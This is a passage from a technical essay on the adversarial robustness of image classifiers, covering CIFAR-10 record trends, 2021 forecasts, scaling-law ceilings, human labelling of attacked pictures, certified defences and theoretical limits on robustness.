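The share of attacked pictures that the best classifier got wrong fell from 55.96% in June 2017, when Madry and colleagues posted their paper, to 34.13% in October 2020, when Gowal and colleagues posted theirs. That is a drop of about 6.5 percentage points a year. By April 2024, when Bartoldson and colleagues posted their paper, the share had fallen to 26.29%, or about 2.2 points a year, so progress on this measure slowed by about two-thirds.

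Percentage points may be the wrong unit for measuring gains in accuracy. An increase from 50% to 60% removes a fifth of the errors, while an increase from 89% to 99% removes ten-elevenths of them, yet both count as ten points. The log-odds scale reflects this difference by converting an accuracy p to ln(p / (1 − p)), the natural logarithm of the ratio of right answers to wrong ones. On this scale, the first increase is 0.4 and the second is 2.5.

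The best classifier gave 0.79 right answers for every wrong one in 2017, 1.93 in 2020 and 2.80 in 2024. In log-odds, it gained 0.27 a year in the first interval and 0.11 a year in the second, a slowdown of 60%. The slowdown is nearly the same in percentage points, because the record accuracy has stayed in the middle of the range, where the two scales are almost proportional. Forecasts depend much more on the choice of scale. If the rate since 2020 continued in percentage points, the record would reach 99% in about 11 years, but if it continued in log-odds, that would take about 33 years. The second estimate is more sensible, because a steady gain in points would eventually carry accuracy past 100%, but the rate may not stay steady on either scale.

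The result depends more on which classifiers we compare than on which scale we use. The 2020 record relied on outside photographs, while the 2023 and 2024 records used synthetic images, which RobustBench does not count as extra data. The synthetic images had to make up for the missing photographs before the record could rise. Leaving out every classifier that used outside photographs changes the result.

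| | June 2017 to October 2020 | October 2020 to April 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| All classifiers: robust accuracy | 44.04% to 65.87% | 65.87% to 73.71% |
| Points a year | 6.5 | 2.2 |
| Log-odds a year | 0.27 | 0.11 |
| No outside photographs: robust accuracy | 44.04% to 57.14% | 57.14% to 73.71% |
| Points a year | 3.9 | 4.7 |
| Log-odds a year | 0.16 | 0.21 |

In this second series, progress sped up slightly. Image generators improved a great deal in those years, for reasons largely unrelated to robustness, and adversarial training benefited. The slowdown in the overall record is real, since a defender can use whatever data is available, but much of it reflects a large, one-time gain from outside photographs.

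Progress per paper fell in both series. The literature contained roughly 3,000 papers by the end of the first interval and 9,000 by the end of the second. The overall record therefore rose by about 7 points per thousand papers up to 2020 and by 1.3 points per thousand after that. Without outside photographs, the figures are 4.4 and 2.8. These ratios suggest tractability declined but probably exaggerate the decline, because papers on defending image classifiers, always a minority, must have become a smaller share of the total as researchers turned to language models.

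### What forecasters expected in 2021

We can also compare the record with what people expected at the time. In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher at Berkeley, held a contest on the forecasting platform Hypermind. Between 60 and 70 people predicted the best published results on four benchmarks, including robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, at the end of June each year from 2022 to 2025. Each benchmark had a prize pool of $5,000.

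| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU (multiple-choice exams) | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Something Something v2 (recognising actions in video) | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| CIFAR-10 under attack | 70.4% | 66.6% |

Robustness was the only benchmark on which progress fell short of the forecast. Steinhardt found this somewhat worrying because it suggested that AI systems' abilities were advancing quickly while their safety was not. He also pointed out that the robustness result was less surprising than the MATH and MMLU results, which fell outside the forecasters' 90% ranges.

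The forecasters expected a gain of about four points in a year, but there was none. The question resolved at 66.6%, a result from March 2021, several months before the contest began. But the record tends to stay flat and then jump, and in 2023 Wang's classifier passed the level that forecasters had expected for 2022. Anyone judging the field by the flat year alone would have underestimated it.

Steinhardt's second review, *AI forecasting two years in* (2023), left out the robustness forecast and discussed only MATH and MMLU, which he considered the most notable of the four benchmarks. By then the best result on MATH had risen from 6.9% at the start of the contest to 69.6%. Over the same two years, robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose by about four points.

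### Where more computing leads

Larger networks and more training images have raised the record so far, so increasing both further might solve the problem. Bartoldson and colleagues tested this by fitting a scaling law, a formula that relates a classifier's error to the resources used to train it. They trained networks of eight sizes, from 6 million to 316 million weights, on up to 100 million synthetic images. They also varied image quality, which they measured by FID, a standard score for how much a set of generated images differs from real ones (zero is a perfect match).

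For perfect synthetic images, one version of their formula is

L = 6.69 / N^0.24 + 9.89 / D^0.23 + 0.48,

where L is the error in the TRADES sense, N the number of weights and D the number of training pictures. The first term shrinks as the network grows, and the second shrinks as the number of pictures grows. The last term, 0.48, stays the same however much anyone spends. Bartoldson and colleagues convert the error into accuracy under attack with a straight line, accuracy ≈ 1.2575 − 0.7496 L, fitted to their own results. An error of 0.48 corresponds to an accuracy of about 90%, which is the projected ceiling.

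Because the exponents are small, progress toward this ceiling is very slow. Halving the first term takes a network 18 times as large, and halving the second takes 20 times as many pictures. The computing needed for training grows with the product of network size and number of pictures, so halving both terms takes more than 350 times as much. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that matching human accuracy would take about 10^30 arithmetic operations, even with unlimited perfect data. That would take 25,000 of the advanced AI chips available in 2024 around 3,000 years, and is some 700 million times the computation the team used for its record classifier.

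The formula accurately predicted the errors of classifiers trained on two sets of synthetic images that had not been used to fit it, and the settings chosen with it produced the new record. But the estimate for human accuracy relies on extrapolating the formula across almost nine powers of ten, far beyond any training run. The ceiling also depends on the version of the formula and the quality of the synthetic images. A second version, with a constant term of 0.52 instead of 0.48, would put the ceiling at about 87%. The first version puts it at about 84% with the best synthetic images Bartoldson and colleagues had, which were not perfect.

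All the constants also come from one family of networks and one training recipe. The projection is good evidence that scaling up this recipe will not solve the problem at any realistic price, but it is much weaker evidence about methods that nobody has tried. Bartoldson and colleagues draw a similar conclusion and call for more efficient training algorithms and better network designs. Their result fits one of the three meanings of "intractable", that the problem is impossible with present methods.

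### Pictures that no longer show their label

The 90% ceiling could be an artefact of the formula or reflect something about the test. To find out, Bartoldson and colleagues looked at the 2,629 of the 10,000 test pictures that their best classifier got wrong under AutoAttack. Three team members sorted the attacked pictures into the ten categories and rated their confidence as low or high. GPT-4, a language model that accepts images, did the same. The three people then sorted the original, unattacked pictures.

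On average, people correctly labeled about 64% of the attacked pictures, roughly 25% less than for the originals. Some attacked pictures did look like something else. In one, the attack altered a horse so that people saw a different animal. The only correct answer on the test is still "horse", so a classifier that gives the same answer as people is marked wrong.

Bartoldson and colleagues accepted a picture as valid if at least two of the four participants labelled it correctly, or if one did so with high confidence. By this rule, 727 of the 2,629 pictures were invalid. In 39% of the invalid pictures, most participants made the same mistake as the classifier. The rest showed no clear object.

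If people would also have classified the other 7,371 pictures correctly, their average accuracy on the whole test would be 90.46%, very close to the projected ceiling. This is weak confirmation of the ceiling, because the participants were three colleagues who knew about the research and the attack was designed to fool the classifier. An attack designed to fool people might lower their accuracy further, so the 90.46% is not directly comparable to the classifier's 73.71% as a measure of robustness.

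The result does show that a bound of 8/255 is too loose for some pictures. The bound is meant to guarantee that the correct label stays the same, but on pictures this small it sometimes allows an attacker to change what the picture shows. A classifier that sees as people do therefore cannot get a perfect score. Bartoldson and colleagues propose removing these invalid pictures from the test and argue that researchers should design attacks that preserve the label.

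Removing the invalid pictures raises the classifier's accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49% and estimated human accuracy from 90.46% to 96.46%, so the gap stays at about 17 points. The invalid pictures are a reason not to expect a score of 100%, but they do not explain why the record is 74%, since nearly three-quarters of the classifier's failures under attack were on valid pictures.

The problem may grow as classifiers improve. Bartoldson and colleagues cite a finding by Gaziv and colleagues that people are more easily fooled by pictures made to attack a robust network than by those made to attack an ordinary one. An attacker can fool a weak classifier with changes that mean nothing to a person, but more often has to change what the picture appears to show to fool a stronger one. Invalid pictures may also affect training. In one example, the ten-step training attack changed a picture of a horse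 so that it could show either a horse or a dog, and adversarial training would still teach the classifier to call it a horse.

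## Image classifiers with proven guarantees

A better attack could still lower the adversarial training record of 73.71%. Certified defences remove this doubt by replacing the attack with a proof for each picture.

*On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018) gives an example of an adversarial image that an attack test missed. The standard multi-step attack, run on a handwritten eight with 200 steps and ten random starting points, did not change the network's label from "eight". An exhaustive search within the same perturbation bound then found a version that the network labelled "two".

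### What a certificate covers

A certificate gives a distance from a picture within which the classifier's answer cannot change. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) point out in *Lipschitz Thinking*, a tutorial on one family of certified networks, that this makes the answer stable but not necessarily correct. If a classifier labels a truck "cat" with high confidence, the certificate only guarantees that it will also label every picture within that distance "cat". Certified accuracy therefore excludes pictures that the classifier labels wrongly, even if they have certificates.

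A classifier can also be easy to certify without being robust. For a linear classifier, a simple formula gives the distance from any input to the nearest point where the answer changes, but that distance may be tiny. Adversarially trained networks are more robust but hard to certify. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (De Palma, 2026) reports on one that was 41.62% accurate under AutoAttack at 8/255. A verifier, a program that looks for a proof, had up to ten minutes for each of the first 500 test pictures and certified none.

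Checking robustness exactly is computationally hard. Most of these networks consist of units that pass on positive values and replace negative ones with zero. An exact check may have to consider every unit in both states, and each unit doubles the number of combinations. Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that the task is NP-complete, so every known method has an enormous running time in the worst case. Researchers therefore use cautious checks, which may fail to certify a robust picture but never certify a vulnerable one, and they train or design classifiers so that these checks succeed more often.

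### Interval bound propagation

The least computationally demanding of these checks treats all the permitted versions of a picture as a box and calculates how large the box could become at each layer of the network.

1. Replace each colour value with its full permitted range, such as 112 to 128 for the red value of 120.
2. Where a layer multiplies its inputs by weights W and adds constants b, keep track of the centre of the box, μ, and its half-width, r. The new centre is Wμ + b. The new half-width is |W|r, where |W| is W with all its minus signs removed.
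3. Where a layer replaces negative values with zero, do this to both ends of each interval.
4. At the end, take the lowest possible score for the correct category and the highest possible score for every other category. If the correct category still wins, no permitted change can alter the answer.

Suppose a unit subtracts an input of 0.4 from an input of 0.5, and each input may change by up to 0.1 in either direction. The centre of the result is 0.1 and the half-width is 0.2, so the result lies between −0.1 and 0.3. After the third step, the interval runs from 0 to 0.3.

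The scores in the fourth step are the worst corner of the final box. Gowal and colleagues train the network on that corner as well as on the ordinary picture, with the error

L = κ · ℓ(z, y) + (1 − κ) · ℓ(ẑ, y),

where z is the ordinary set of scores, ẑ the worst corner, y the correct label and ℓ the usual measure of error. They begin with κ = 1 and ε = 0, which is ordinary training, then gradually lower κ to 1/2 and widen the box, because training is unstable if the box is large from the start. Calculating the box takes about as much work as two forward passes, compared with 20 for the ten-step attack in adversarial training.

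Adversarial training and interval training both aim to limit a classifier's worst possible error. *Towards Stable and Efficient Training of Verifiably Robust Neural Networks* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2019) explains that an attack finds a lower bound on this error, so lowering that bound may leave a worse error undiscovered. Interval training instead lowers the upper bound given by the box, which does limit the worst error.

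However, the box contains many combinations of values that no picture can produce. If two units always have the same value, somewhere between 0 and 0.3, their difference is zero, but interval arithmetic puts it anywhere from −0.3 to 0.3. Over several layers, the bounds can become too loose to be useful for an ordinary network. Gowal and colleagues found that training largely solves this problem, because the weights change until the bounds become tight. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, they raised certified accuracy from the previous best of 21.78% to 32.04%.

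Tighter bounds do not necessarily help. Zhang and colleagues trained a small network with boxes, then checked it with boxes and with two methods that usually give tighter bounds. Boxes failed to certify 73% of pictures, while the other two methods failed on 83% and 91%, because the network had adapted to the check used in training. Training on the tighter bounds alone can also take hundreds of times as long as ordinary training. Zhang and colleagues combined boxes with one of the tighter methods and certified 33.06% of pictures.

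RobustBench lists a classifier from that paper with a certified accuracy of 32.24% and an accuracy of 32.64% under AutoAttack. Its true robust accuracy must lie between these two figures, which are only 0.4 percentage points apart. But the classifier labels just 44.73% of ordinary pictures correctly and ranks near the bottom of the list.

### Randomised smoothing

Unlike interval training, which requires a network that suits the check, randomised smoothing works with any classifier because it uses only the classifier's answers. The method in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) adds random noise to many copies of a picture, runs the classifier on each and returns the most common label. The noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ and is much larger than the changes an attacker may make. A small change to the original picture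 shifts the distribution of noisy copies only slightly, so it can alter only a limited share of the labels.

To find that limit, suppose that the classifier gives label A to a share pA of the noisy copies and the runner-up, B, to a share pB. An attacker changes the picture by δ, whose Euclidean length is ‖δ‖. Let Φ(t) be the probability that a standard normal random number is below t, and let Φ⁻¹ be its inverse. Cohen and colleagues work out which classifier, out of all those consistent with pA, would lose the most votes for A. It is one that divides the space of pictures with a flat boundary at right angles to δ, and for that classifier A's share falls to Φ(Φ⁻¹(pA) − ‖δ‖/σ). By the same reasoning, B's share can rise to at most Φ(Φ⁻¹(pB) + ‖δ‖/σ). A is certain to stay ahead as long as

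Φ⁻¹(pA) − ‖δ‖/σ > Φ⁻¹(pB) + ‖δ‖/σ,

which holds for every change shorter than

R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB)).

Cohen and colleagues also prove that nobody can certify a larger radius from these two shares alone.

If σ = 0.25, on a scale where colour values run from 0 to 1, and the classifier labels 90% of the noisy copies "cat" and 10% "dog", the certified ℓ2 radius is about 0.32. This is 0.125 × 2.56, since Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.1) about −1.28. Changing all 3,072 colour values of a CIFAR-10 picture by the same amount produces an ℓ2 change of √3,072, or about 55.4, times that amount, so the certificate covers such a change only up to about 1.5/255 per value. Covering every change permitted at 8/255 would require a radius of about 1.74.

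That radius is far out of reach at this noise level, because certifying it would require the classifier to mislabel no more than about two noisy copies in a trillion. Heavier noise extends the radius but makes the picture harder to recognise. On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues' classifier was right on 67% of ordinary pictures at σ = 0.25 and on 44% at σ = 1. They note that larger pictures remain recognisable under heavier noise, which partly offsets the problem. However, later proofs show that smoothing works especially poorly for ℓ∞ bounds as the number of values in a picture grows.

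Nobody can calculate pA exactly for a neural network, so the certificate depends on sampling. The procedure uses 100 noisy copies to guess the winning label and 100,000 more to find a value that pA almost certainly exceeds, then sets pB to one minus that value. If it cannot show that the label wins more than half the votes, it abstains. For each picture, the chance that it returns too large a radius is at most 0.1%. The number of copies also limits the radius. Even if all 100,000 copies receive the same label, the procedure can certify a radius of at most about 3.8σ, or 0.95 in the example above.

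Certification took 15 seconds for each CIFAR-10 picture and 110 seconds for each ImageNet picture on a single graphics card. Predicting a label without calculating a radius took only 0.15 seconds with 100 copies of an ImageNet picture, but with so few votes the classifier abstained on 12% of pictures. An attacker who stays just inside the certified radius can also make abstentions much more common, and in a deployed system an abstention may itself be a failure.

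Smoothing was the first certified method to work on full-sized ImageNet pictures. Cohen and colleagues certified 49% of them at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5, while random guessing would classify 0.1% correctly. But if a change of that size is spread evenly over the roughly 150,000 values in a picture, each value changes by only about a third of one brightness level out of 255.

### Removing the noise first

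A smoothed classifier has to recognise very noisy pictures, so designers used to train one specially. In *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022) instead used a diffusion model, which turns noise into pictures, to clean each noisy copy before an ordinary classifier labelled it. They found the stage of the diffusion process that has as much noise as smoothing adds, and ran the model from there for a single step instead of the hundreds it would use to generate a picture. Using one step was faster and more accurate, perhaps because each further step adds new noise and loses some of the original picture.

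Carlini and colleagues certified 71.1% of ImageNet pictures at radius 0.5, compared with a previous best of 57%, using models that anyone could download and no further training. Accuracy on ordinary pictures was 82.8%. The guarantee is the one Cohen and colleagues proved, which applies here because their theorem makes no assumptions about the classifier. At radius 3, the method certified only 13.1% of pictures, fewer than several specially trained classifiers did. On CIFAR-10 at radius 0.5, it certified 65.5% after some extra classifier training, compared with 43% for Cohen's method.

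Certification still requires a lot of computation. Carlini and colleagues' CIFAR-10 system processes 825 pictures a second on an advanced graphics card, so certifying one picture with 100,000 noisy copies takes about two minutes, and certifying the whole test set takes about two weeks. Later work has tried to reduce this computation or get better results from it. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025) trains an additional model to choose the amount of noise, which took eight graphics cards 63 hours on ImageNet. *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces* (2026) reports certifying pictures 9 to 12 times faster than diffusion systems, though diffusion systems still certify more ImageNet pictures.

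### The record at 8/255

The best certified results at the standard ℓ∞ bound come from a third approach, which limits how fast a network's scores can change. Designers build each layer with a Lipschitz constant of 1, meaning that its output can change by at most as much as its input. The whole network then also has a constant of at most 1. In the ℓ∞ version, changing the picture by 8/255 can lower the leading score by at most 8/255 and raise the runner-up by at most the same amount. If the gap between them is more than 16/255, the answer cannot change. The classifier computes these scores in one forward pass, so a certificate needs no further passes and has no sampling error.

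SortNet, a network of this kind, held the record in 2022. In *Raising the Bar for Certified Adversarial Robustness with Diffusion Models*, Altstidl, Dobre and colleagues (2023) added 10 million synthetic images to its training data and gained another 1.39 points.

| Classifier | Year | Certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 | Accuracy without attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, as listed by RobustBench | 2019 | 32.24% | 44.73% |
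| SortNet | 2022 | 40.39% | 54.84% |
| SortNet with synthetic images, Altstidl and colleagues | 2023 | 41.78% | 54.75% |
| De Palma | 2026 | 35.05% | 55.18% |

The 2023 figure still appears to be the record. De Palma's 2026 result, achieved by training with a mixture of attacks and interval bounds, is the best for standard networks. De Palma acknowledges that Lipschitz networks remain ahead at this bound and suspects that standard networks may have a fundamental limitation there. *CTBENCH* (2024) re-ran several versions of interval training under the same conditions and likewise found certified accuracies of 32% to 35%.

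Certified accuracy rose by about ten points in 2018, when interval training was introduced, and by about ten more over the next four and a half years. It has not visibly risen since. The gap between certified accuracy and the accuracy from adversarial training has widened from about 26 points in 2019 to 32.

Much of that gap comes from mistakes on unaltered pictures. The 2023 SortNet mislabels 45% of them, while the best adversarially trained classifier mislabels about 6%. Of the pictures each labels correctly, SortNet can certify 76% and the adversarially trained classifier withstands AutoAttack on 79%. Certified classifiers make fewer mistakes on unaltered pictures when the bound is smaller. At 2/255, De Palma's classifier labels 81.59% of them correctly and has a certified accuracy of 64.43%.

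### How firm the gains are

If the proof and the code are right, no later attack can break a certificate within its bound. Altstidl and colleagues' gain of 1.39 points is about the size of the *MeanSparse* gains that disappeared under a better attack, but it can't be reversed that way, so it is firmer evidence of progress.

Small gains can also mislead because each proof applies to one finished classifier, and training the same design again gives a slightly different one. De Palma trained each version six times and found an average certified accuracy of 35.05% (±0.50) with the new method and 34.89% (±0.39) without it. Every certificate is valid, but the difference may be due to chance. The new method clearly improved only ordinary accuracy, by about one percentage point.

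A certificate covers only changes within its bound. *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* (2025) reports a classifier with a certified accuracy of 70.6% on CIFAR-10 within an ℓ2 radius of 36/255, or about 0.65/255 per value when spread evenly. That percentage is close to the adversarial training record, but under an ℓ∞ attack at 8/255, the same classifier was right on only 21.0% of pictures.

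Progress under ℓ2 bounds has continued and has begun to benefit from scale. Earlier Lipschitz classifiers mostly had 32 million weights or fewer, and making them larger soon stopped helping. In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) reduced the computation needed to keep each layer's Lipschitz constant at 1 during training, and built networks with one to two billion weights. Their networks' accuracy kept rising with size, and their certified accuracy on ImageNet at radius 1 was up to eight percentage points higher than that of earlier Lipschitz classifiers.

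Researchers have explored scale much less at the ℓ∞ bound of 8/255. De Palma used a seven-layer network, and so did *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) a few months later, to keep results comparable with earlier work. Altstidl and colleagues enlarged their ℓ2 networks but not SortNet, because SortNet's computing needs grow with the square of its size. The flat record since 2023 is therefore weaker evidence of a limit than the slowdown in adversarial training, where researchers have measured the gains from larger networks and more data.

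## Whether theory shows the problem to be unsolvable

Proofs provide evidence about tractability beyond the record of failed defences. Since 2018, researchers have proved several limits on robustness, each for a simplified version of the problem. How much a limit matters for real classifiers depends on how closely its assumptions match real data.

### Errors that are never far away

In *Adversarial Spheres*, Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) built an artificial task in which they knew everything about the data. Each input is a point with 500 coordinates. Half the points lie on a sphere of radius 1 and half on a concentric sphere of radius 1.3, and the classifier has to tell which sphere a point is on. They trained a network on 50 million points and found no errors when they tested it on 20 million more. They then found errors with an attack that moved points along the surface of their own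 sphere, so the correct answer never changed. The average distance from a point on the inner sphere to the nearest error was 0.18. By comparison, the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

The explanation is geometric. In high dimensions, nearly all of a sphere's surface lies close to its equator, whichever direction we call north. Suppose a classifier gets 1% of the inner sphere wrong. Even if all the errors sit in one cap around the north pole, the cap must reach almost to the equator to contain 1% of the surface, so most points are near its edge. An isoperimetric inequality, a theorem about which shapes have the smallest surroundings for their size, shows that any other arrangement would bring the errors closer still. The average distance to the nearest error is therefore at most about

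Φ⁻¹(1 − μ) / √n,

where μ is the error rate, n the number of coordinates and Φ⁻¹ the same inverse function as in randomised smoothing. With 500 coordinates, an error rate of 1% gives a distance of about 0.10. To double that distance, the classifier would have to cut its errors to about one in 600,000.

This limit disappears if the classifier makes no errors, which is possible on this task. Gilmer and colleagues trained a simpler network with a structure suited to the spheres, and it learned a perfect boundary when given unlimited training points. When trained on only a million points, it made no errors in 20 million random tests but still had adversarial examples. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) describes another near-perfect robust classifier for the same task.

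On MNIST's handwritten digits, the link between errors and robustness is looser. Gilmer and colleagues constructed a hypothetical set of errors that covered 1% of the digits but lay at an average distance of 6.59 from them. A real network with an error rate of 0.7% had errors only 1.3 away, so it could have become much more robust without becoming more accurate. They concluded that if similar limits held for real pictures, robustness would still be possible but would require classifiers with fewer ordinary errors.

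Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, proved a more general result. They treat a picture as a point in a cube, with every colour value between 0 and 1, and allow any classifier that gives every point a label. Take a category that the classifier assigns to no more than half of the cube. For a random picture from that category, the chance that the classifier either gets it wrong or changes its answer after an ℓ2 change of at most ε is at least

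1 − U · exp(−2πε²) / (2πε).

U is the category's highest density divided by the density of pictures spread evenly over the whole cube. Evenly spread pictures are pure noise and have U = 1. For them, the formula gives a chance of at least 93% at RobustBench's ℓ2 budget of 0.5.

But if U is above about 15, the formula gives a negative number at that budget and so guarantees nothing. Real photographs are far more concentrated than this. Even CIFAR-10-sized pictures of pure noise would have a U of 2^3,072 if each colour value used only half its range, and the formula would then guarantee nothing until ε reached about 18. For ℓ∞ attacks at 8/255, it guarantees nothing even when U = 1. Shafahi and colleagues explain that a better proof would not help much for ℓ∞ attacks, because some sets come close to matching the formula.

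Shafahi and colleagues also examined the common belief that larger pictures are inherently harder to defend. If we enlarge a digit by replacing each pixel with a block of b by b identical pixels, the ℓ2 change needed to fool every possible classifier grows exactly b times. The picture's own ℓ2 norm grows by the same factor, so the change needed stays the same relative to the picture. Ordinary networks became easier to fool on the enlarged digits, which Shafahi and colleagues attribute to the training. CIFAR-10 was much harder to defend than digits with about the same number of pixel values, so the variety of the pictures seems to matter more than their size. They call the question in their title "ill-posed", because the answer depends on the data, the attacker and the measure of distance, and nobody knows the exact distribution of real images.

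Later work has extended these limits without removing that uncertainty. *Generalized No Free Lunch Theorem for Adversarial Robustness* (2018) covers more distributions than the spheres. On the spheres, a classifier could avoid the limit by making no ordinary errors. *Classifier-independent Lower-Bounds for Adversarial Robustness* (2020) discusses limits that hold even for such classifiers, but only for data whose geometry makes attacks unavoidable. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025) proves that adversarial examples exist for networks with random weights. This helps explain why networks are vulnerable before training, but does not limit what training can achieve.

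### A task where accuracy and robustness conflict

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, constructed a task on which no classifier can be both very accurate and robust. Each example has a label y, which is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and two kinds of feature:

- one strong feature, x₁, which equals y with probability p and −y otherwise;
- d weak features, each a random number from a bell curve with mean ηy and standard deviation 1.

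With p = 95%, d = 10,000 and η = 0.03, a single weak feature is almost useless, but the average of all 10,000 has a mean of 0.03y and a standard deviation of 0.01, so its sign matches the label about 99.9% of the time. An ℓ∞ attacker who can change every feature by 2η, or 0.06, can move that mean to −0.03y, making the sign wrong about 99.9% of the time. The strong feature is always +1 or −1, so a change of 0.06 hardly affects it.

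In about 5% of ordinary examples, the strong feature disagrees with the weak ones, and the weak ones are right. After the attack, they disagree in about 95% of examples, and the strong feature is right. A classifier that uses both kinds of feature can't distinguish ordinary disagreements from those the attacker created, so it must treat them alike. If it is 99% accurate on ordinary examples, it can follow the strong feature in at most a fifth of disagreements. Its accuracy under attack is therefore at most a fifth of 95%, or 19%.

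"Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy" describes a classification task in which the two goals conflict. One strong feature matches the label with probability p, here 95%, and small perturbations cannot flip it. Many weak features are each slightly correlated with the label, and small perturbations can reverse that correlation. A classifier with an ordinary accuracy of 1 − δ has a robust accuracy of at most δp/(1 − p) on this task. A classifier that uses only the strong feature scores 95% with or without an attack. The conflict is part of the data distribution, so more training data does not remove it.

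The result requires a strong feature that is sometimes wrong and an attacker who can make the weak features look as if they came from the other label. *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (2018) argues that such an attacker does not produce proper adversarial examples. In the case it considers, the label is +1 but the strong feature is −1. After the attack, the weak features also point to −1, so all the evidence available to the classifier supports the answer "−1". This resembles the attacked CIFAR-10 horse in which people saw a different animal. Part of the conflict therefore comes from scoring the classifier against the original label even when the input no longer supports it.

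The CIFAR-10 record also suggests that real classifiers have not yet reached the limit set by a trade-off of this kind. Between 2017 and 2024, the record-holding classifiers became more accurate on both attacked and unattacked pictures. If the 2017 classifier had been at that limit, researchers could not have improved both.

### Categories that lie far apart

If a picture of a cat and a picture of a dog differed by less than twice the perturbation bound, an attacker could turn both into the same picture, and no classifier could label it correctly for both. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, checked whether this happens in four standard datasets. In CIFAR-10, any two training pictures from different categories differ by at least 54/255 in at least one colour value, while the bound of 8/255 requires only 16/255. Pictures from different categories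 in the other datasets were also far enough apart, once Yang and colleagues had set aside a few very noisy pictures and duplicates with conflicting labels.

Yang and colleagues then proved that a perfect robust classifier exists whenever the categories are more than twice as far apart as an attacker can move a picture. This classifier chooses the category whose nearest possible member is closest to the picture. Suppose every cat is at least 2r from every dog. A cat picture starts at distance 0 from the cats and at least 2r from the dogs. If an attacker moves it by less than r, it is still less than r from the cats and more than r from the dogs, so the classifier still answers "cat". Yang and colleagues also built neural networks that were both accurate and robust on some of the datasets, to show that networks can represent such classifiers.

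This is a good reply to the claim that accuracy and robustness must conflict on these datasets, but it does not show how to train the classifier. The proof uses every possible picture in each category, while a training program has only a sample. The separation between categories is also less impressive than it looks, because two unrelated photographs with 3,072 colour values will nearly always differ a lot in at least one of them. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they measured datasets, not the underlying distribution. A dog picture that nobody has collected could be close to a horse picture, and the altered pictures that people mislabelled suggest this may sometimes happen.

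The other common argument that a robust classifier is possible comes from human vision, since small pixel changes rarely seem to bother people. Tsipras and colleagues question how much this proves, because machines are more accurate than people on some benchmarks, perhaps by using fragile features that people ignore. Researchers also disagree about how robust people are. The reading list *Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning* (2018) includes a paper by Elsayed and colleagues on adversarial examples that fool people who have limited time to look. The *‘adversarial examples’ directory*, a bibliography on gwern.net, lists a paper by Guo and colleagues whose title suggests that adversarially trained networks may already be as robust as biological neural representations. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that people would classify about 90% of attacked CIFAR-10 pictures correctly, which weakly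 supports the argument from human vision.

### Requirements that grow with the picture

Yang and colleagues found that adversarially trained networks did much better on their training pictures than on new ones. Dropout, a standard technique that switches off random parts of a network during training, narrowed this gap, and they concluded that the training methods were at fault. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) also argues that the difficulty lies in learning robust classifiers that work on new pictures, and it stresses the amount of training data.

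*Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) proved that robust learning can require far more data than ordinary learning. The result holds for any training method and any type of model, but it assumes that the data come from a simple mathematical distribution. According to *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022), when each category is a bell-shaped cloud of points and the attack is ℓ∞, the extra data needed grows at least in proportion to √d, where d is the number of values in each input. For CIFAR-10, √d is about 55. Photographs do not form bell-shaped clouds, so this figure cannot be used to predict how much data they require, but the result fits the record on CIFAR-10, where most of the progress came from additional pictures. The result also leaves open the possibility of achieving robustness with enough data.

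Bubeck and Sellke, in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry* (2021), proved a similar requirement for the size of the network. They consider a model with N adjustable weights that fits n training examples so closely that it matches even the random noise in their labels. The model's Lipschitz constant, which limits how fast its output can change, is then at least of the order of

√(n·d / N).

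Fitting n training examples smoothly requires roughly n·d weights, where d is the number of values in each input, although n weights would be enough to fit the labels without smoothness. For CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training pictures of 3,072 values each, n·d is about 154 million. The best adversarially trained classifier has 366 million weights, so this requirement does not obviously prevent it from fitting the data smoothly.

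The theorem assumes noisy labels and inputs that are spread out in the same sense as points on a high-dimensional sphere. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* relaxes the second assumption, and *Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness* (2026) extends the result to other kinds of data and to models with several outputs. The explicit formula in *Four Extensions* has a factor of 1/512, which makes the limit trivial for networks of practical size on a dataset as small as CIFAR-10. The theorem still establishes how the required network size grows. It gives only a necessary condition, so a network with enough weights may still be fragile.

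The most restrictive of these results concerns one method, randomised smoothing. In *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images*, Blum, Dick and colleagues (2020) proved that to guarantee a fixed ℓ∞ bound, the variance of the noise on nearly every pixel value must grow in proportion to the number of pixel values, d. This is because an ℓ∞ change of size ε can have an ℓ2 length of up to ε√d, which is about 12 for a full-sized ImageNet picture when ε is 8/255. Even if the classifier labelled 99% of the noisy copies correctly, certifying an ℓ2 radius of 12 would take noise with a standard deviation more than five times the whole range of a colour value, which would make the picture unrecognisable to people.

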